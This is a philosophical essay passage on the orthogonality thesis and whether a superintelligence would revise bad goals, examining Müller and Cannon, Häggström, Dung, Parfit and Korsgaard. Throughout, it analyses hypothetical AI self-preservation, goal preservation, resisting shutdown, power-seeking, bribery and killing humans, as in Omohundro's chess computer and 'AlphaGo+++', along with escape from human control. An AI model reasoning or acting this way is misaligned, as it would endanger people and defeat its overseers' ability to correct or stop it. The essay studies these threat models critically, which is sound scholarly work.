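An obvious reply is that general intelligence includes instrumental intelligence. A machine that beats people at everything also beats them at planning, and any level of planning skill can go with any goal. Müller and Cannon answer that the orthogonality thesis would then hold for only a part of the machine's intelligence, and they are right about the logic. People of any age can have good eyesight, and every airline pilot has it, but no pilot is six years old, because flying also takes abilities that six-year-olds lack. General intelligence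 might likewise include an ability that rules out counting sand for its own sake, and Müller and Cannon think the ability to reflect on goals is one.

### General intelligence in both premises

One way to repair the argument is to interpret "intelligence" as general intelligence in both premises. Premise 2 would then be the claim that a mind with all the cognitive abilities of a human, and more, could have any goal.

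Müller and Cannon find this hard to believe because people think about their goals, especially when two of them conflict, and sometimes change them on ethical grounds. Philosophers who write about moral responsibility take this ability for granted, since they usually hold a person responsible for an action only if that person could respond to reasons for and against it, including moral reasons. Someone brought up to count sand or make paperclips could think about that goal and give it up. Why couldn't an intellect that greatly exceeds ours do the same?

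They add that decision theorists have said very little about this ability. They quote the philosopher Olav Vassend, who finds it puzzling that writers in the field ignore the possibility of updating a utility function. The formal theory allows an agent to keep its probabilities fixed and change its utilities.

But "reflecting on goals" can mean several things. If the sand-counter wonders whether to replace its sieves with scanners, it is reflecting on a subgoal, as any competent planner does. If it wonders whether the number of grains is worth knowing at all, it is reflecting on its final goal. If it then stops wanting the count for its own sake and starts fighting dengue fever instead, it has revised its final goal. A machine could reflect on its subgoals without questioning its final goal, and could question its final goal without revising it.

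Müller and Cannon list four ways in which a generally superintelligent agent might hold on to a bad goal. It might be unable to reflect on its goals, or able to but never do so. It might reflect on them but never revise them, or revise them but not act on the revision. They reject all four on the single ground that people sometimes do reflect on their goals, revise them and act accordingly.

The objection doesn't follow from the human evidence, which shows that general intelligence allows an agent to revise its goals, not that it makes an agent do so. The orthogonality thesis is only the claim that very intelligent agents with worthless goals are possible, and the fact that people sometimes revise their goals can't rule that out. The variety of human goals that Armstrong lists, from saints' to serial killers', is evidence for the thesis.

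In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), the mathematician Olle Häggström considers the four possibilities separately. He agrees that a superintelligence would be able to reflect on its goals, because people can and a superintelligence by definition outdoes them.

Häggström also rejects the idea that an AI might revise its goals and not act on the new ones. He defines an AI's goal as whatever the AI acts to achieve, so an AI that is still counting sand still has counting as its goal. This is mostly a matter of labels. A machine that concludes that counting is pointless, but counts anyway, hasn't revised its final goal in Häggström's sense. It may well have had the moral insight that Müller and Cannon are interested in, but it would be just as hard to stop.

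Häggström is sure that a superintelligence would reflect on its instrumental goals, since working out what to do next is a large part of being intelligent. He is much less sure that it would reflect on its final goals. People seem to examine their lives more than other animals do, and "extrapolating wildly" from this suggests that a superintelligence would do so even more. But he considers the question open and thinks the answer may depend on how its designers build it.

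He thinks that a superintelligence would rarely revise its final goal, because it would judge any proposed change by the goal it already had. The exceptions he allows are odd. Suppose a more powerful machine orders a paperclip maximiser to care about ecosystems instead, and threatens to destroy every paperclip it finds if the maximiser refuses. If the maximiser obeys, it will get a permanent, mountain-sized heap of 10^17 paperclips. The maximiser would change its final goal because that would lead to more paperclips.

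Totschnig (2020) does not side with Müller and Cannon here, although he argues in *Fully Autonomous AI* that a general AI may well come to change its final goal. He considers the objection that readiness to reconsider one's final goal is a hallmark of intelligence and finds it inconclusive. Human intelligence is the only kind we know at first hand, so it is hard to tell which of its features any intelligent agent would share. He rests his own case on a different argument, about how an agent's understanding of the world affects what its goal means to it.

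Müller and Cannon can therefore claim that a superintelligence, in the broad sense, could ask whether its goal was worth having. But their objection also requires that it would give up a goal that wasn't worth having, and their only support for this is the example of people, who don't always give up such goals.

### Instrumental intelligence in both premises

If both premises instead refer to planning skill, Premise 2 is not in doubt, but a machine with only instrumental intelligence might not escape human control.

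Müller and Cannon allow that such a machine could be superintelligent, but they have misgivings, because predicting a world full of people seems to require understanding their intentions and ethical thinking. They point out that the game-playing systems AlphaGo and AlphaZero already plan far better than people at their games, and nobody fears that these systems will end humanity. A chess program has no information about the world beyond the board, or even about what the pieces look like, so it is hard to see how its planning would ever come to include anything else.

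The AI researcher Steve Omohundro described a chess computer with the goal of maximising its chess performance. After much self-improvement, it realises that it would play better with more computing power, a secure supply of electricity and a guarantee of its own survival. In Müller and Cannon's retelling, it might also study its opponents' psychology or decide that the safest course is to kill everyone. They stress that the computer becomes dangerous only when it looks beyond chess moves to its wider situation.

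Müller and Cannon call this moving between frames. The term comes from the frame problem in AI, which in its most general form is the problem of specifying what is relevant in a given situation. An adult playing chess with a small child may reflect that the point is for both of them to enjoy themselves, and let the child win. She may also stop playing because something more important has come up. Müller and Cannon consider the ability to move between frames an important feature of general intelligence.

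Their main example is an army. A foot soldier looks for good ways to carry out his orders. He may think hard about how to stay alive, but his orders define the problem. The general has to keep working out what the problem is as the battle changes, and she may choose to lose one battle to win the war. Calling both of them problem solvers would hide the difference between doing well within one frame and moving among many.

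This leaves the defender of the risk argument with a dilemma, because a machine that stays within a narrow frame is no threat to humanity, while one that can widen its frame has begun to do what general intelligences do. Müller and Cannon see no reason why such a machine should stop before it examines its own goals. Russell says that a robot would see that it can't fetch the coffee if it's dead. They ask why a robot that can work this out couldn't also work out that it should think about whether to fetch the coffee.

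The examples don't support so much, though. When the general gives up a battle to win the war, she is revising a subgoal. She doesn't ask in the story whether the war is worth winning, and brilliant generals have fought for terrible causes. Omohundro's computer is also reasoning about subgoals when it looks for electricity. The adult at the chessboard is a better case for Müller and Cannon, because she seems to abandon the goal of winning. But she probably wanted a pleasant afternoon with the child all along, and never wanted to win for its own sake.

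The machine's goal also gives it a reason to think about some questions and not others. The sand-counter needs to know whether the island will cut off its power, because a power cut would spoil the count. It has no similar need to know whether the count is worthwhile. It might consider that question anyway, but its ability to plan for power cuts doesn't show that it would.

Müller and Cannon also conflate being instrumental with being narrow. AlphaGo is harmless because it knows only about Go, but a machine could pursue its goal just as single-mindedly and know about everything. Legg and Hutter's measure is thoroughly instrumental, yet no agent scores higher on it than AIXI, which considers every environment that fits its experience. Müller and Cannon themselves observe that AIXI cannot revise its reward function. It therefore combines the widest possible frame with a fixed goal, which is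 the combination they say they can't find. No computer could run AIXI, so this doesn't prove that anyone could build such a machine, but it shows that the idea is not contradictory.

Researchers who discuss artificial general intelligence (AGI) mostly use "general" to mean broad. According to *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024), they widely assume that intelligence is a means to whatever ends an agent has. On this usage, an AI's intelligence can be both general and instrumental, so the index *g* in Premise 1* can stand for intelligence that doesn't include judgment about ends.

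Müller and Cannon come close to granting this. They write that notions of intelligence may form a continuum, from the strictly instrumental, through notions that allow some widening of frames, to unlimited consideration of goals. They add that there may be technical ways to design a machine in the middle. Such a machine would be enough for the risk argument.

### What an improved AlphaGo could think

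Müller and Cannon try to show that any stopping point is arbitrary by imagining "AlphaGo+++", a hugely improved AlphaGo with instrumental superintelligence. They list fourteen thoughts and say that the risk argument lets the machine have only the first four:

- It could win by bribing its opponent with money from a bank robbery.
- It can't win if someone turns it off.
- The more it dominates the world, the better its chances.
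- Killing all humans would improve its chances, so it should do so.

The machine supposedly can't think the other ten thoughts. These include the thoughts that it is more honourable to win by superior play than by bribery, that the machine is responsible for its actions, that world domination may involve suffering and rights violations, and that killing all humans has negative utility, other things being equal. They also include the thoughts that keeping a promise is better than breaking it, that the machine should avoid stabbing people because it hurts them, and that some things matter more than winning at Go.

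Defenders of the risk argument can worry about a machine without assuming that it lacks the forbidden thoughts. That assumption would be arbitrary, because some of those thoughts are partly predictions. For example, it is an ordinary fact that stabbing hurts people, and a machine that didn't know this would be bad at threatening them.

Häggström points out that "accessible" is ambiguous. A proposition is weakly accessible to a machine if the machine can consider whether it is true, and strongly accessible if the machine can also conclude that it is true. All fourteen thoughts are weakly accessible to a superintelligence, because people can consider them. Strong accessibility depends on which propositions are true. For example, greater intelligence makes the proposition that the moon is made of green cheese less accessible in the strong sense, because an intelligent agent is good at avoiding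 false beliefs.

He then argues that some of the moral thoughts are false from the machine's point of view. To an agent that cares only about winning at Go, "negative utility" means fewer wins. If killing all humans doesn't change the number of wins, then killing them has zero utility, and the machine is intelligent enough to know this.

The distinction is a good one, but this use of it assumes that "utility" means whatever the machine's goal is. Müller, posting as VCM on an online forum, later explained that by maximal overall utility he and Cannon meant what the philosopher Jeremy Bentham would have meant, the most pleasure and the least pain. If "negative utility" uses the word in the same sense, the machine may well be able to conclude that killing everyone would have negative utility.

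Häggström has a better reply to this reading. The machine could agree that killing everyone would reduce the balance of pleasure over suffering, and still ask why it should care, since it wants to win at Go. A machine that can consider a moral claim and conclude that it is true might still not be moved to act on it. This reply doesn't require the machine to think that moral claims are false, and it allows that the machine might know more about ethics than any human.

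One forum reader applied the lists to a human by imagining someone who learns that everyone around them is an unconscious character in a simulation, and that all the real people are in secret prisons and will go free only if white wins a certain game of Go. This person would gladly bribe the opponent, take great care to stay alive, and want as much power as possible. They would understand the thought that bribery is dishonourable but consider it irrelevant. The story shows that someone who understands every thought on both lists can still act on only a few of them. It doesn't show that anyone could care about Go for its own sake, because this person has a very good reason for wanting white to win.

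### Relativism and missing motivation

Müller and Cannon find no single notion of intelligence that makes both premises true, so they ask whether either of two extra assumptions would help.

The first is relativism, the view that nobody can reflect on goals, human or machine, because any judgment that one goal is better than another already relies on a goal. On this view, people who think they are reflecting on goals are mistaken, and orthogonality holds for general intelligence too. But a relativist who warns about human extinction can mean only that extinction is bad by their own standards, and can't discuss the matter with someone who would welcome it. Müller and Cannon say that if the risk argument depends on relativism, its defenders should say so and argue for relativism, and that these defenders have done neither.

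Häggström calls this a straw man. He is very sceptical about objective moral truth, yet he discusses the merits of ethical positions almost every day. In any case, the risk argument doesn't need relativism. A machine could count sand even if doing so were objectively worthless, just as people do things they have good reason not to do.

Müller and Cannon also suggest that a superintelligence might see what is right but lack the motivation to do it. Philosophers have long discussed a human version of this, weakness of will, though some, such as Kant, hold that real moral insight brings motivation with it. Müller and Cannon ask whether moral insight is possible without moral motivation, whether a superintelligence could have no motivation at all, and whether such a superintelligence would be dangerous.

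Only the first of these questions matters here. A machine with no *moral* motivation can have plenty of other motivation, as the sand-counter does. A machine with no motivation at all would presumably do nothing, but nobody who worries about sand-counters is worried about that kind of machine.

Müller and Cannon also say that anyone who adopts this suggestion can discard the orthogonality thesis. They describe the thesis as denying any relation between intelligence and the ability to reflect on goals, which seems to be a misunderstanding. Dung points out in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* that the thesis is about intelligence and final goals, not intelligence and moral reasoning. However well a superintelligence reasoned about what it ought to do, it might not care. Dung accepts that it could probably reconsider its goal, but adds that it might have no motive to change it. Moral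 insight without moral motivation is therefore one way the thesis could be true of a generally intelligent machine.

If an agent can truly understand what is right without being moved by it, both premises can use general intelligence. But if anyone who truly understands what is right must be moved by it, Müller and Cannon's objection is much stronger than their examples make it look. Häggström agrees that his reply would mostly fail if there were moral truths that any sufficiently intelligent agent would both discover and obey.

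### Whether all intelligence is instrumental

Häggström also claims, more boldly, that all intelligence is instrumental, so no separate kind is needed. As he reads them, Müller and Cannon think that general intelligence includes non-instrumental skills, which get in the way of an agent's goals and so would stop a machine from turning the world into paperclips. He denies that such skills exist, arguing that even the maximiser that gives up its goal under threat is reasoning about how to get more paperclips. He says he would struggle to name an aspect of intelligence that serves no goal, and he challenges his opponents to find one.

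The challenge is less difficult than it looks, because an ability can serve a goal and do other things as well. A hospital might pay a philosopher to judge which aims are worth pursuing, and she might take the job to pay her rent. Her skill then serves a goal, but it doesn't follow that it is only a skill at reaching goals. Nor does it follow that using it will leave her own goals unchanged, since her arguments might convince her to resign.

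Häggström suggests that people's flexibility about goals may be a symptom of confusion. We don't know clearly what our final goals are, if we have any, so we try out one after another and are easily influenced by other people. A superintelligent paperclip maximiser, by contrast, knows exactly what its final goal is. He says its closest human equivalent may be the drug addict who robs his mother to pay for heroin. The addict is a strange example of wholehearted dedication, because many addicts wish they didn't want the drug. Few people would say that addicts who have stopped wishing this see their final goals more clearly than the rest.

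Häggström's defence of the risk argument doesn't depend on the claim. It requires only that a machine could have the skills to escape human control without those skills making it give up a bad goal, whatever other kinds of intelligence there may be.

### The exchange with forum readers

Cannon posted the paper on the forum and asked for criticism, and he and Müller replied to it. The discussion changed the argument, perhaps more than either had expected.

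One reader objected to the wording of Premise 1 because most people who worry about superintelligence think that it *could* escape human control, not that it certainly would. Müller, replying as VCM, said that they had meant "definitely" and that perhaps the argument didn't require it. An argument about risk can work with weaker versions of both premises. According to *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), the orthogonality thesis says roughly that training an AI to be very good at means-ends reasoning doesn't guarantee that it will have any particular final goal, such as human welfare. A critic of this version would have to show that general intelligence guarantees decent goals, or at least makes them very likely.

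Other readers argued that when people seem to change their final goals, they are usually changing subgoals. Someone who wants chocolate, reads about the fat in it and changes their mind probably cared more about being thin all along. Müller admitted that he and Cannon had no theory of how goals are related. He wrote that goals might form a hierarchy, and that an agent might need some fixed goal to judge anything at all. If so, reflection could never change everything an agent wants, and reading "intelligence" as general intelligence in both premises looks more promising than the paper suggests.

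The readers' explanation works well for chocolate, but less well for Totschnig's example of someone who devotes years to a political cause and then gives it up for their family. One can always say that some deeper goal lay behind both, but such a goal is easy to invent afterwards. Häggström has the same difficulty. When the biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked him why a paperclip maximiser couldn't come to see that ecosystems matter more, he answered that if it switched, paperclips had never been its final goal. No change of mind could count as evidence against a theory defended in this way.

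Müller also said that he and Cannon assumed the results of reflecting on goals would not be random. But goals that change in a regular way could still become terrible. Häggström, developing a suggestion of Armstrong's, pictures an agent's goal as moving through a space of possible goals and asks where it could settle. It could settle almost anywhere if the orthogonality thesis is true, but in only one place if every sufficiently intelligent agent would find and follow a single true morality. There might also be a moderate number of places where it could settle, some good for people and some not, in which case designers would have to start their machine near a good one.

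Reflection could even make a safe machine dangerous. In *Existentialist Risk*, an interview for Blackman's podcast, Ariela Tubert and Justin Tiehen argue that an AGI would have the intellectual capacity needed for freedom, including the freedom to reject the values people gave it. A machine built to fight dengue fever might reflect on that goal and decide to count sand instead.

Near the end of the exchange, Müller restated the argument with two premises. The first is that if there is a realistic prospect of a superintelligent AI that is out of human control and can have any goals, then AI poses an existential risk. The second is that there is such a prospect. The conclusion is that AI poses an existential risk. This version is valid and doesn't use a word in two senses. Müller now doubts the second premise because he thinks a machine general enough to escape human control would be too general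 for orthogonality to hold.

The charge of ambiguity has thus become a claim about which minds are possible. To support it, Müller and Cannon would have to show that a machine able to plan across the whole world would also tend to drop bad goals, and their examples of the chess player and the general don't show this. Other critics challenge a different part of the risk argument. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), for instance, disputes the claim that agents with very different goals would all seek power.

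Müller and Cannon accept in their paper that a highly capable instrumental AI could do great, perhaps catastrophic, damage if people designed or used it badly. Müller told the forum that they were only testing the best argument for existential risk they could find. He also admitted that they had left "instrumental intelligence" somewhat under-defined, as something like what a person would do with a given utility function. He doubted that this picture of a person inside the machine captures what a real machine would do. He wrote that those who rely on it need to give a more detailed account, based on the machines people are actually creating and not just on the standard theory of rational choice.

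## The view that reason can judge ends as well as means

Müller and Cannon's example of people did not show that a mind able to question a worthless goal would also give it up. Some philosophers argue on other grounds that certain ends are mistakes, no matter who has them or how well that person plans. If they are right, the sand-counter is making a mistake, but it would take a further argument to show that a superintelligence would notice the mistake and correct it.

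### Future Tuesday Indifference

The best-known example comes from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A man cares equally about pleasure and pain in every part of his future except Tuesdays. When a Tuesday arrives, he minds pain as much as anyone does, but he never minds the prospect of pain on a future Tuesday. He would therefore choose an agonising operation next Tuesday over a much milder one on Wednesday. He knows how much the operation will hurt, that he is the one it will hurt, and that "Tuesday" is only a name on a calendar, so his preference doesn't come from any confusion. Parfit calls this Future Tuesday Indifference and thinks it is irrational.

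The man passes Hume's test, because he believes nothing false and chooses suitable means. But his example suits Parfit's purpose better than the sand-counter's would. A critic of the sand-counter has to say that the count is worthless, and the sand-counter has no other values to appeal to. Parfit's man already cares about pain for its own sake, so a critic only has to point out that nothing about the pain changes at midnight on Monday.

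Parfit's example is hard to extend to other goals. His man ignores his own pain on Tuesdays, so he treats similar pains differently. A sand-counter that cares equally about every grain on every day makes no such distinction. To show that the sand-counter is unreasonable too, a critic has to claim that ignoring everyone's suffering is as unreasonable as ignoring one's own on Tuesdays. Some moral realists do claim this. They think that happiness matters more than paperclips, that this is about as obvious as the fact that the day of the week makes no difference to how bad a pain is, and that a mind far cleverer than ours could hardly miss it.

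Bostrom replies that the man could have "impeccable instrumental rationality, and therefore great intelligence", even if his preference is irrational. Parfit could accept that, because his target was the theory that what people have reason to do depends only on what they want. If that theory were true, the man would have good reason to choose the agonising operation, and Parfit thinks he plainly doesn't. The example works only if someone could know all the facts, reason well and still have the absurd preference, so it can't be used to show that a very intelligent agent could not have absurd preferences.

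### Hortense and her Tuesday self

Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, argues that Bostrom's reply conflicts with something else Bostrom believes. He borrows Hortense, a character the philosopher Sharon Street used in 2009 to work out what life would be like for a person with Future Tuesday Indifference. Hortense books painful surgery for a Tuesday and declines most of the anaesthetic to save money. But she knows that when Tuesday comes she will be horrified and cancel. She therefore has to defeat her Tuesday self, perhaps by hiring thugs to carry her to the hospital, and her Tuesday self will remember every detail of the plan. Street is more tempted to say that two agents are at war in one body than that Hortense is one rational agent with odd tastes.

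Suppose the anaesthetic costs $100 and on Tuesday Hortense would pay $5,000 to avoid the pain. On Sunday she gives the pain no weight, so declining the anaesthetic looks like a gain of $100, but on Tuesday it looks like a loss of $4,900. If the thugs charge more than $100, hiring them isn't worth it even on Sunday. Street notes that Hortense might pay for the anaesthetic to avoid the fuss, and Petersen remarks that she would then behave as sensible people do, though for different reasons.

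Bostrom holds that almost any intelligent agent has an instrumental reason to keep its final goals unchanged, because its future self will then keep working towards them. He calls this goal preservation "goal-content integrity". Hortense seems to change her final goal twice a week, once when Tuesday begins and again when it ends. Petersen concludes that she is instrumentally irrational by Bostrom's standard, so she can't be an example of perfect planning for an absurd end. A commenter on *John Danaher on the Superintelligent Will*, a LessWrong discussion, likewise attributes the problem to a utility function that doesn't stay constant.

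Petersen's objection weakens the example more than it weakens the orthogonality thesis, since the sand-counter wants the same thing every day. Goal preservation would not lead Hortense towards better goals either. As the LessWrong commenter points out, on any other day of the week she gains nothing, by her own reckoning, from starting to care about future Tuesdays. The change that would serve her Sunday goals is to make her Tuesday self accept the pain. Her Tuesday self would then stop opposing her other selves, and she would hold the same absurd preference stably and consistently. An agent that revises its goals by the standard of the goals it already has becomes more consistent, but not necessarily more sensible.

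Petersen's second objection is that Bostrom's reply needs a sharp line between instrumental and final goals. He thinks the line blurs when a goal is complex, because it is hard to separate working out what one ultimately wants from working out how to get it. He also cites the philosopher Michael Smith, who concluded from Parfit's example that there is no clear distinction between theories of rationality with purely procedural principles, about how a person's attitudes should fit together, and theories that add principles about what to want. But the two kinds of theory might well share the principle of paying equal attention to equal pains, while a ban on counting sand is harder to see as procedural.

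Street herself was defending Future Tuesday Indifference. Besides Hortense, she imagined a man, Indy, whose strange evolutionary history transforms him every Tuesday. He still feels pain on those days, but he is as calm about it as a Buddhist monk walking on hot coals, and equally calm when he looks ahead to it. Indy seems eccentric but not irrational.

In *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference*, Chappell (2009) replies that Indy isn't really indifferent to Tuesdays. If he were locked in a dungeon without a calendar, he could tell it was Tuesday because pain had stopped bothering him. He avoids distress, and pain happens not to distress him on Tuesdays. Chappell therefore offers him a choice between two sessions in a machine that can produce any experience. The Tuesday session gives him intense suffering and brainwashes him into believing it is Wednesday, so he loses his usual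 Tuesday calm. The Wednesday session gives him moderate suffering. If Indy picks Wednesday, he cares about Tuesday suffering after all, and if he picks Tuesday, he no longer looks reasonable.

In Chappell's version of Future Tuesday Indifference, the agent's psychology is the same all week, so no part of the agent works against another and Petersen's objection no longer applies. Chappell concludes that genuine Future Tuesday Indifference seems as irrational as ever, and most readers will probably agree. That intuition gives anyone who shares it a reason to believe in ends-rationality, but it is not evidence that a capable machine could not have the preference.

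### Korsgaard on why anyone should take the means

Christine Korsgaard (2008) argues in *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason*, first published in 1997, that nobody can be required to take the means to an end unless there are also ends that people are required to have. Most philosophers take it for granted that practical reason requires people to take the means to their ends, and argue about whether it requires anything else, such as morality or prudence. Korsgaard asks why taking the means is required at all. Her argument that reason can judge ends does not depend on intuitions about odd preferences.

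She thinks both traditional explanations fail. The empiricist one, which philosophers usually trace to Hume, can't explain how the requirement guides anyone, and the rationalist one can't explain how it motivates anyone. Broome's man in the burning hotel intends to live but sits singing on the windowsill. If a person's end is simply whatever he is most inclined to pursue, then by sitting there the man shows that he would now rather sing than live, and he is taking the means to that end. Every apparent failure to take the means would turn out to be a change of end, so nobody could ever break the requirement, and it would not tell anyone what to do.

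A rationalist says instead that it is simply a fact that people ought to take the means to their ends. But the man could know this fact, just as he knows how high the window is, and go on singing. Telling him that he also ought to act on such facts wouldn't help, because he could ignore that fact too.

Korsgaard follows Kant in basing the requirement on the agent's autonomy. Roughly, a person who wills an end makes a law for himself, which is more than noticing what he is inclined to do. The law must still bind him when he would rather do something else, so he must see the end as something he has reason to pursue regardless of his inclinations. If no end could be like that, he would have nothing to hold himself to.

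Korsgaard's argument is a problem for anyone who says that the sand-counter ought to replace its clogged scanners but that there is no fact about whether it ought to want the count, because she argues that the first kind of "ought" depends on the second. Finlay (2023), in *Against All Reason?*, places her argument in a wider dispute. Followers of Hume explain "ought" through desires and aversions, while followers of Kant think it expresses a command of reason that holds whatever anyone desires. If even the norm of taking the means to one's ends is independent of desire, the Humeans seem to have no principled way to reject other norms that are independent of desire.

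Finlay responds by doubting that the norm exists. He thinks a satisfactory version would have to be one that people could reasonably be expected to follow but could also violate. In *Against All Reason?*, he examines versions by Henry Sidgwick, Jean Hampton and Korsgaard, and finds that some meet the first condition and others the second, but none meets both. A Humean who accepts this avoids Korsgaard's conclusion by giving up a norm that most people thought was obvious.

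Wallace (2001), in *Normativity, Commitment, Instrumental Reason*, tries to keep the requirement to take the means to one's ends without claiming that reason requires certain ends. He agrees with Korsgaard that people don't have to take the means to whatever they desire, and that choosing is more than desiring. But he denies that choosing an end involves approving of it, because people often pursue ends they disapprove of, and do it cleverly. He explains the requirement by the beliefs that go with an intention. A man who intends to escape believes that he can. If he also believes that he can escape only if he decides to use the window, and knows that he hasn't decided to, his beliefs conflict, whether or not his life is worth saving.

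Even if Korsgaard is right and Wallace wrong, her conclusion about what agents are required to do doesn't contradict Bostrom's definition, which is about what they are able to do. A route-finding program can pick the quickest way to a pointless destination without being subject to any norm. Korsgaard could say that the sand-counter has no reasons and is not a rational agent, but it would still replace the scanners.

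### Gibbard's coherent Caligula

Petersen describes a more ambitious Kantian view, which he thinks Korsgaard has defended best. On this view, anyone who seeks a consistent policy for acting thereby becomes ethical. If this view is right and intelligent agents have to be coherent, every superintelligence will be ethical. The philosopher Allan Gibbard replied in 1999 that it seems possible for a Caligula who seeks to maximise suffering in the world to be thoroughly coherent.

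The historical Caligula, a Roman emperor with a reputation for cruelty, probably wasn't very coherent, but the imaginary one could be. He doesn't think his own pain matters more than other people's, and he would volunteer to be a victim if that increased the total suffering. He would say he'd like it very much if everyone behaved as he does. People usually argue with a wrongdoer by pointing to a double standard, which wouldn't work on him because he applies the same standard to himself.

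A Kantian therefore has to find a less obvious inconsistency, and the philosopher Alan Gewirth thought he had found one in all immoral agents. Armstrong mentions Gewirth's *Reason and Morality* (1978) because András Kornai used it as a starting point for work on the morality of AI. Gewirth argued, roughly, that no agent can pursue any purpose without some freedom and well-being, so every agent must claim a right to its own freedom and well-being. The agent's only ground for this claim is that it is an agent, so it must grant the same right to all other agents or contradict itself.

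The sand-counter could agree that it needs certain things without claiming a right to them. It needs electricity, so it will try to stop the islanders from cutting off the supply, but it doesn't have to think they would wrong it by doing so. If it never claims a right for itself, consistency doesn't oblige it to grant one to anybody else.

Imagining Caligula does not settle the matter, because we can also imagine someone who reasons brilliantly about everything except evolution, which he rejects, and it would be foolish to expect this of a superintelligence. But that person has to keep explaining away fossils, anatomy and genetics. Defenders of the Kantian view need to say what Caligula has to explain away, and so far they have not found anything that he is bound to accept.

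### What Kantians and Humeans should expect of machines

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010) brought this old disagreement into the debate about AI in *The Singularity*. He thinks most plans for controlling the values of a superintelligent machine assume, as Hume did, that values are independent of intelligence. If Kant was right instead, people will be less able to constrain the machine's values, but the more rational it is, the better its values will be. Such a machine would not count sand just because a company wanted it to, but its values might suit everyone else.

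A post on the Oxford University Press blog (2015) argues that the Humean expectation is more reasonable. Superintelligence might grow out of programs for making paperclips, fighting wars, playing the stock market, proving theorems or keeping lonely people company, and the post argues that it would be ridiculous to expect all of these to want the same things. This shouldn't worry a Kantian much, because programs with equally varied origins would all agree that 17 is prime, and Kantians think that reason settles moral questions too.

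The post's better argument is that any Kantian convergence would apply only to rational agents with conscious goals, plans and values. A machine might be extremely good at changing the world to suit its ends without having any of these. Kant's theory could then be true of every rational agent and still not cover the machine people were worried about. Armstrong points out that nobody expects the trigger of a cruise missile to block the explosion because people will die, and he asks whether an "ultra-smart bomb" would be any different.

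Wright and Sparks (2023), in *Toward Substantive Models of Rational Agency in the Design of Autonomous AI*, would not call such a bomb intelligent, because they think a machine that doesn't do what there is good reason to do isn't really intelligent, however sophisticated its methods. They welcome Stuart Russell's proposal that machines should be uncertain about what people want and try to find out, which is at least a kind of reasoning about ends. But people sometimes want things that are pointless or bad, and a machine that served those wants efficiently would be intelligent by Russell's standard but not by theirs. Wright and Sparks want engineers to build machines that assess for themselves which ends are good, though they don't expect these machines to have the freedom that Kant thought morality required.

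This may be an unwise aim for AI research, since a machine that judges ends for itself may judge them badly. As an argument about definitions, it somewhat supports Bostrom's view, because Wright and Sparks think that AI research has been producing the wrong kind of machine and needs to change direction. It would not need to if machines that became good at finding means also automatically came to respond to good reasons.

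### From moral truth to moral motivation

Another argument does not require Caligula to be incoherent. He could simply be wrong, and a superintelligence might be too well informed to agree with him. Dung takes this argument from a 2018 paper by Häggström and sets it out in order to reject it:

- There are objective moral truths (moral realism).
- It is possible to know them (the denial of moral scepticism).
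- A superintelligence would therefore know them.
- Anyone who sincerely judges that they morally ought to do something is motivated to do it (a strong form of moral internalism).
- A superintelligence would therefore be motivated to do what it morally ought to do.

These are not fringe opinions. Bourget and Chalmers, in *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, report the views of 1,785 English-speaking philosophers on 100 questions. Dung gives the figures for metaethicists, who specialise in questions about the nature of morality:

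| Question | Accept or lean towards | Accept or lean towards | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral realism or anti-realism? | Realism 65.35% | Anti-realism 25.88% | 11.40% |
| Moral internalism or externalism? | Internalism 41.18% | Externalism 44.80% | 16.74% |

Externalists deny that moral judgments necessarily motivate. The specialists' views on this question are close to those of the profession as a whole. PhilPapers' *Survey Results* put internalism at 41.01 per cent among all respondents. Dung says moral scepticism plays only a minor role in current debates, though the survey didn't ask about it.

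But the argument depends on both realism and internalism. If metaethicists' answers to the two questions were unrelated, about 27 per cent would favour both (0.65 × 0.41). Dung thinks that realists are more likely than others to be externalists, which would make the share lower. Many internalists also accept only a weaker form of internalism than the argument uses.

Even if moral truths are knowable, the claim that a superintelligence would know them also needs support. A machine capable of taking over the world would surely know calculus, and some realists ask why it would master abstract truths about numbers but miss moral ones. Perhaps errors are easier to detect in mathematics. A false mathematical claim contradicts something a mathematician can prove, but Caligula's morality apparently doesn't contradict anything he accepts. A reasoner that improved its moral views by removing inconsistencies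 might therefore end up with the consistent morality nearest to its starting point. Realists who think they have found the moral truth may have got there partly because they started from good moral views, and a machine might start from bad ones.

History offers weak evidence that clever people see moral truths more easily. In a summary of his paper, Dung cites the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's observation that very few great scientists of the twentieth century supported the Nazis. Werner Heisenberg is perhaps the most striking exception. Most of the outstanding researchers in Germany and Austria left, and according to Dung, their intellectual ability seems to have helped them see what was wrong with Nazism. But many of them were Jewish and would have had to leave whatever they thought. Armstrong's list of scientists points the other way, running from Darwin, whom he calls very humanitarian,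 through the vindictive Newton to the physicist Philipp Lenard and the Japanese army doctor Shirō Ishii, whom he counts among the few scientists who had the opportunity to do real evil and took it. Dung and Armstrong both rely on hand-picked examples, which can't show how closely intelligence and decency go together.

### Dung on understanding without caring

Dung's reply to Müller and Cannon also applies here. He argues that a superintelligence could reason superbly about what it ought to do without caring about it. To show why a superintelligence might have no motive to change its goal, Dung gives the example of a footballer who wants his team to win. If the footballer stopped wanting this, he might join the other side, so the change would be bad judged by his current goal.

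People seem to change their final goals for moral reasons, and Dung offers two explanations for why a machine might not. He first suggests that people's real final goals could be basic biological drives, such as the drives for food and oxygen, which nobody revises. This is hard to reconcile with the fact that some hunger strikers starve to death for a cause. His second suggestion is more modest and more plausible: people and AI systems are very different, so intelligence could influence final goals in people but not in machines.

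Internalism ties moral judgment to motivation, which is supposed to rule out understanding without caring, but many internalists allow exceptions. Some claim only that moral judgments motivate people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, and a machine might be neither. Many also allow that other motives can outweigh moral motivation, so the sand-counter's wish for the count could still prevail.

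Dung then assumes the strong version, to make things harder for himself. The usual objection to it is the amoralist, a person who understands morality very well in theory and is completely unmoved by it. An example would be a professor of moral philosophy who gives excellent advice and publishes admired papers on duty, but never feels any inclination to do her duty. Psychopaths may be real examples. Strong internalists usually accept that such a professor could exist, but deny that she sincerely judges that she ought to do anything. On one account, which goes back to R. M. Hare, she uses "ought" in inverted commas, to mean what other people call obligatory. On another, she isn't fully competent with moral words.

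So strong internalism restricts only what counts as a moral judgment, not what an agent can otherwise know, say or do, just as the definition of "bachelor" doesn't stop any bachelor from getting married. If a superintelligence declares that killing is wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips, an internalist will conclude that it didn't mean what it said, which Dung observes is not comforting.

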